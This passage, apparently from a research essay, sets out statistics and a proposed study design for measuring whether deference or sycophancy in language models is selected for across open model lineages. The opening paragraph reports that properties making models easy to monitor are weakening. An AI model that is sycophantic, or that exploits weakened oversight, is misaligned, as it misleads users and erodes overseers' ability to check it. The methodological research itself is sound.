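Internal measurements may also become less reliable over time. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, concluded that current methods of overseeing models, including internal measurements, depend on conditions that are likely to weaken. It recommended that developers track and report such changes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI's test results since then suggest many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. If a measurement tracks deference well in version one but badly in version four, its loss of accuracy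 could be mistaken for a decline in deference.

### How many trials, and how many lineages?

A few hundred questions are enough for a rough measurement of deference, but rare dispositions need far more. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of never seeing it in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations therefore has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 conversations.

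Estimating the behaviour's rate takes even more trials. If the behaviour appears three times in 30,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from one to two per 10,000, a tester would need about 235,000 trials of each generation. Seeing the behaviour once in version three and never in version two is almost no evidence of a change.

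Behaviours that are too rare for an ordinary test to detect could still affect selection. A model that holds 9 million conversations a month would show a one-in-10,000 behaviour 900 times, which may be often enough for users to notice and complain. Companies could then respond to the behaviour.

Asking more questions improves the measurement of each model, but it doesn't provide more lineages. Suppose a tester measures how much deference changed in each of L independent lineages, asking the first and last model n questions each. If drift over the period has a standard deviation of D and the models back down with a probability of about p, the standard error of the average change is

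√((D² + 2p(1 − p)/n)/L).

Asking more questions reduces only the second term. The table uses the earlier figure of 6 points for drift over four generations and a back-down rate of 15%.

| Lineages | Questions per model | Standard error of the average change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 3.9 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 100,000 | 3.0 points |
| 16 | 100 | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

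With four lineages, going from 1,000 questions to 100,000 barely changes the estimate. Sixteen lineages with 100 questions each give a much better estimate and need 1,600 questions per generation instead of 400,000. This assumes that the questions measure separate tendencies and that the lineages share no recent ancestor or source of data. Versions one to four still reflect only three choices by the company, however many questions a tester uses.

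### A minimal study of open model families

Outsiders could already test for selection on deference among open models, because sibling fine-tunes share a parent and have public counts of their descendants. The test would mainly check whether people are more likely to build on the more deferential siblings.

The study could start with eight open base models from different developers. The tester would choose ten pairs of chat fine-tunes in each family. One member of each pair would have at least one declared fine-tune of its own, and the other would have none. Both should date from the same month, at least a year ago, and serve a similar purpose. They should also come from developers with similar followings, because a well-known developer's models will attract more attention whatever they are like. Quantised copies should not count as descendants.

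It may be hard to find enough pairs. IBM's Granite 3.1 family contains 147 models, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, but only five of the base model's eighteen children are fine-tunes, and only two of those have children. The study would need much larger families.

The tester would measure all 160 fine-tunes, the earliest child of each of the 80 fine-tunes that have one, and the eight base models. To estimate chance variation, the tester would also make and measure 30 new fine-tunes, ten from each of three base models, using a new seed and a new sample from the same public data set each time. That makes 278 models.

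The tester would give each model 200 new deference probes and 200 neutral ones with two equally good answers. Every probe would be run three times, with the same temperature, no system prompt and each model's own chat format, for 333,600 trials in total. Before starting, the tester should register the disposition and the main comparison, and exclude any fine-tune whose documentation mentions deference or sycophancy, since its developer may have measured the disposition. Roughly a third of models on Hugging Face have no documentation, so some uncertainty would remain about whether their developers measured it.

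| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Fine-tunes with children against their paired siblings | Selection on deference or something linked to it |
| Children against their own parents | Directed change during later fine-tuning |
| Whether more deferential parents have more deferential children | How much of a difference between siblings passes on |
| Spread among the 30 replicates | Chance change in one generation |
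| Paired siblings' answers to neutral probes | Bias in the choice of pairs, or hitchhiking |

The main comparison treats each of the eight family averages as one independent observation, because a popular early fine-tune can influence a whole family. If deference among siblings has a standard deviation of 6 points, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, provided that the gap is similar in every family. Detecting a smaller gap would require more families rather than more probes. Because the sample contains equal numbers of fine-tunes with and without children, calculating the selection term in the Price equation would also require weighting each fine-tune by its number of children and by how common its type is in the whole family.

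If the fine-tunes with children are more deferential, the tester could repeat the comparison using only pairs with similar scores on a standard capability test. If the gap disappears, that would suggest that people were choosing capable models and deference was hitchhiking on capability. A remaining gap would point to selection for deference itself or for another linked trait, such as friendliness. Either result would apply to people who fine-tune open models, whose preferences may differ from those of a company choosing its next release. The count of children would also miss private fine-tunes and any whose developers did not declare the parent.
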